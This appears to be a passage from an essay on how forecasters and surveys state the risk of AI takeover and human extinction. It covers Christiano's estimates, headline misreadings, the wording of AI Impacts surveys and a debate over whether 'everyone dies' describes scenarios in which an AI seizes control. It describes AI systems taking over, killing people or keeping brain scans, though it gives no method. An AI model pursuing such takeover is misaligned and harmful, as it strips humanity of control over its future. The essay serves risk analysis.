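Christiano's estimates vary widely with the question he is answering. In 2023 he gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, with 15% for AIs that humans build and 7% for AIs that those systems build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, including 11% for deaths caused by a takeover. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within those ten years, which combined the 22% for takeover with 9% for mass deaths from other causes and 15% for failures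 such as a permanent dystopia or collective madness. He warned that the figures had about half a significant digit of precision and changed from day to day.

He published the list because people had misread some numbers he gave on a podcast. At least two headlines used figures from the interview, and neither figure is a probability of human extinction. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave 50% in its headline, from his remark about the chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the top of his 10–20% range for a takeover in which many or most people die.

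A public argument about AI risk in September 2026 produced more of these mismatches. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That description fits Reserve as well as Nothing left, so it doesn't by itself reaffirm a warning about extinction.

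Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of extinction at more than 10% "within the next decade", according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The summary above the article says "this decade", which shortens the period by several years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't be used to rank the three men by pessimism, because Williams's estimate depends on that condition and his overall estimate could be much lower.

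### What the surveys ask

The best-known figures come from surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey that asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Different versions of the question asked about future AI advances in general, human inability to control advanced AI, and the next 100 years. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%.

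Every version joins the two outcomes with "or". On the invented weights, a respondent who thinks Reserve is as severe as extinction would answer 70, and one who thinks it is milder would answer 55. The second respondent might answer lower still if they count happy simulated people as humans who survived. We can't tell from the answers which reading respondents had in mind. Yet the section of the paper that reports them is titled "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?"

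For the general version, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, adds that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Some of that spread could come from people reading the question differently, though there is no way to tell how much. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. He doubts that the models' answers are independent, since they have probably learned from the published surveys. So we can't tell from their agreement on a number which outcome it describes.

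AI Impacts ran a later survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median answer to the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Portfolio warned that the question covers more than extinction. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied.

Small changes in a question can also affect the answers, but their effect is hard to isolate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard an adapted version of the question that added the word "unimpeded". The median answer was in the range 40–60%, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey. The paper lists several other explanations for the difference, including an audience that chose to attend, fixed ranges instead of free answers, and more than two years of progress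 in AI.

### Whether "everyone dies" is a fair summary

Yudkowsky and Soares put "everyone dies" in the title of their book, and other people who worry about AI have argued about whether the phrase is honest. One critic said that anyone who claims a misaligned AI would kill literally everyone must be able to defend the claim, because reasonable people will question it. The critic thought that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hadn't answered the best objections, and that potential allies would have to distance themselves from it.

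Someone replied that most reasonable people would see a world where brain scans survive, possibly to suffer arbitrary cruelty, as equivalent to one where everyone dies, and would find the correction nitpicky because the scenario is no less horrible. Others objected that "killed" and "killed or worse" are different claims. They also thought that if people weren't killed, they would more likely keep a solar system or two and live decent lives, which few would call equivalent to dying.

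The participants were partly imagining different worlds. Some pictured an AI keeping brain scans on a hard drive to trade with aliens. Others pictured a violent coup after which the survivors live fairly normal lives on Earth under surveillance. One participant thought there was a strong argument that the two outcomes are almost equally bad, because humanity loses the galaxies in both, but admitted that every star exploding felt very different to him from the Earth exploding.

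"Everyone dies" is a fair summary of Records, because nobody ever runs the scans. Using the phrase for Scanned assumes that uploads are not the same people as the originals, which is disputed, so a careful writer would add that copies go on living. The phrase is false of Reserve and of the case where an AI spares the Earth, even though humanity has lost its future in both.

### Stating four things separately

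Much of this confusion would go away if forecasters said who dies, whether anyone still has experiences, how good their lives are and who is in control. For Scanned, a forecaster could say that the AI destroys every human body, that copies of everyone keep running and have pleasant lives if software can have experiences, and that no human ever regains control. Readers could use that description whether they think uploads are survivors or impostors. An estimate also needs a date and any conditions it assumes, such as the absence of regulation.

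The strongest objection is that these distinctions make almost no difference to what anyone should do. Greenblatt writes of his own estimates that it probably shouldn't change your actions much whether you think a takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing literal extinction, since humans lose control of the future either way. Christiano also thinks the chance that everyone dies matters but has little effect on his own priorities. Four careful estimates are also harder to remember than one warning, and people who want to ignore the danger can quote the most comforting one. The overall estimate has only half a significant digit of precision, so it may not be worth splitting into four.

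This is a good reason not to put four percentages in a slogan, but it is weaker when people have to choose between ways of reducing the danger. Suppose some research would make an AI slightly kinder after a takeover but no less likely to take over, moving 10 of the invented points from "Nothing left" to "Reserve". Biological extinction falls from 55 to 45, while loss of control stays at 70. Someone who tracks only extinction will think the research achieved a great deal, and someone who tracks only control will think it achieved nothing. They can't argue sensibly about whether to fund it until they notice that they are measuring different things.
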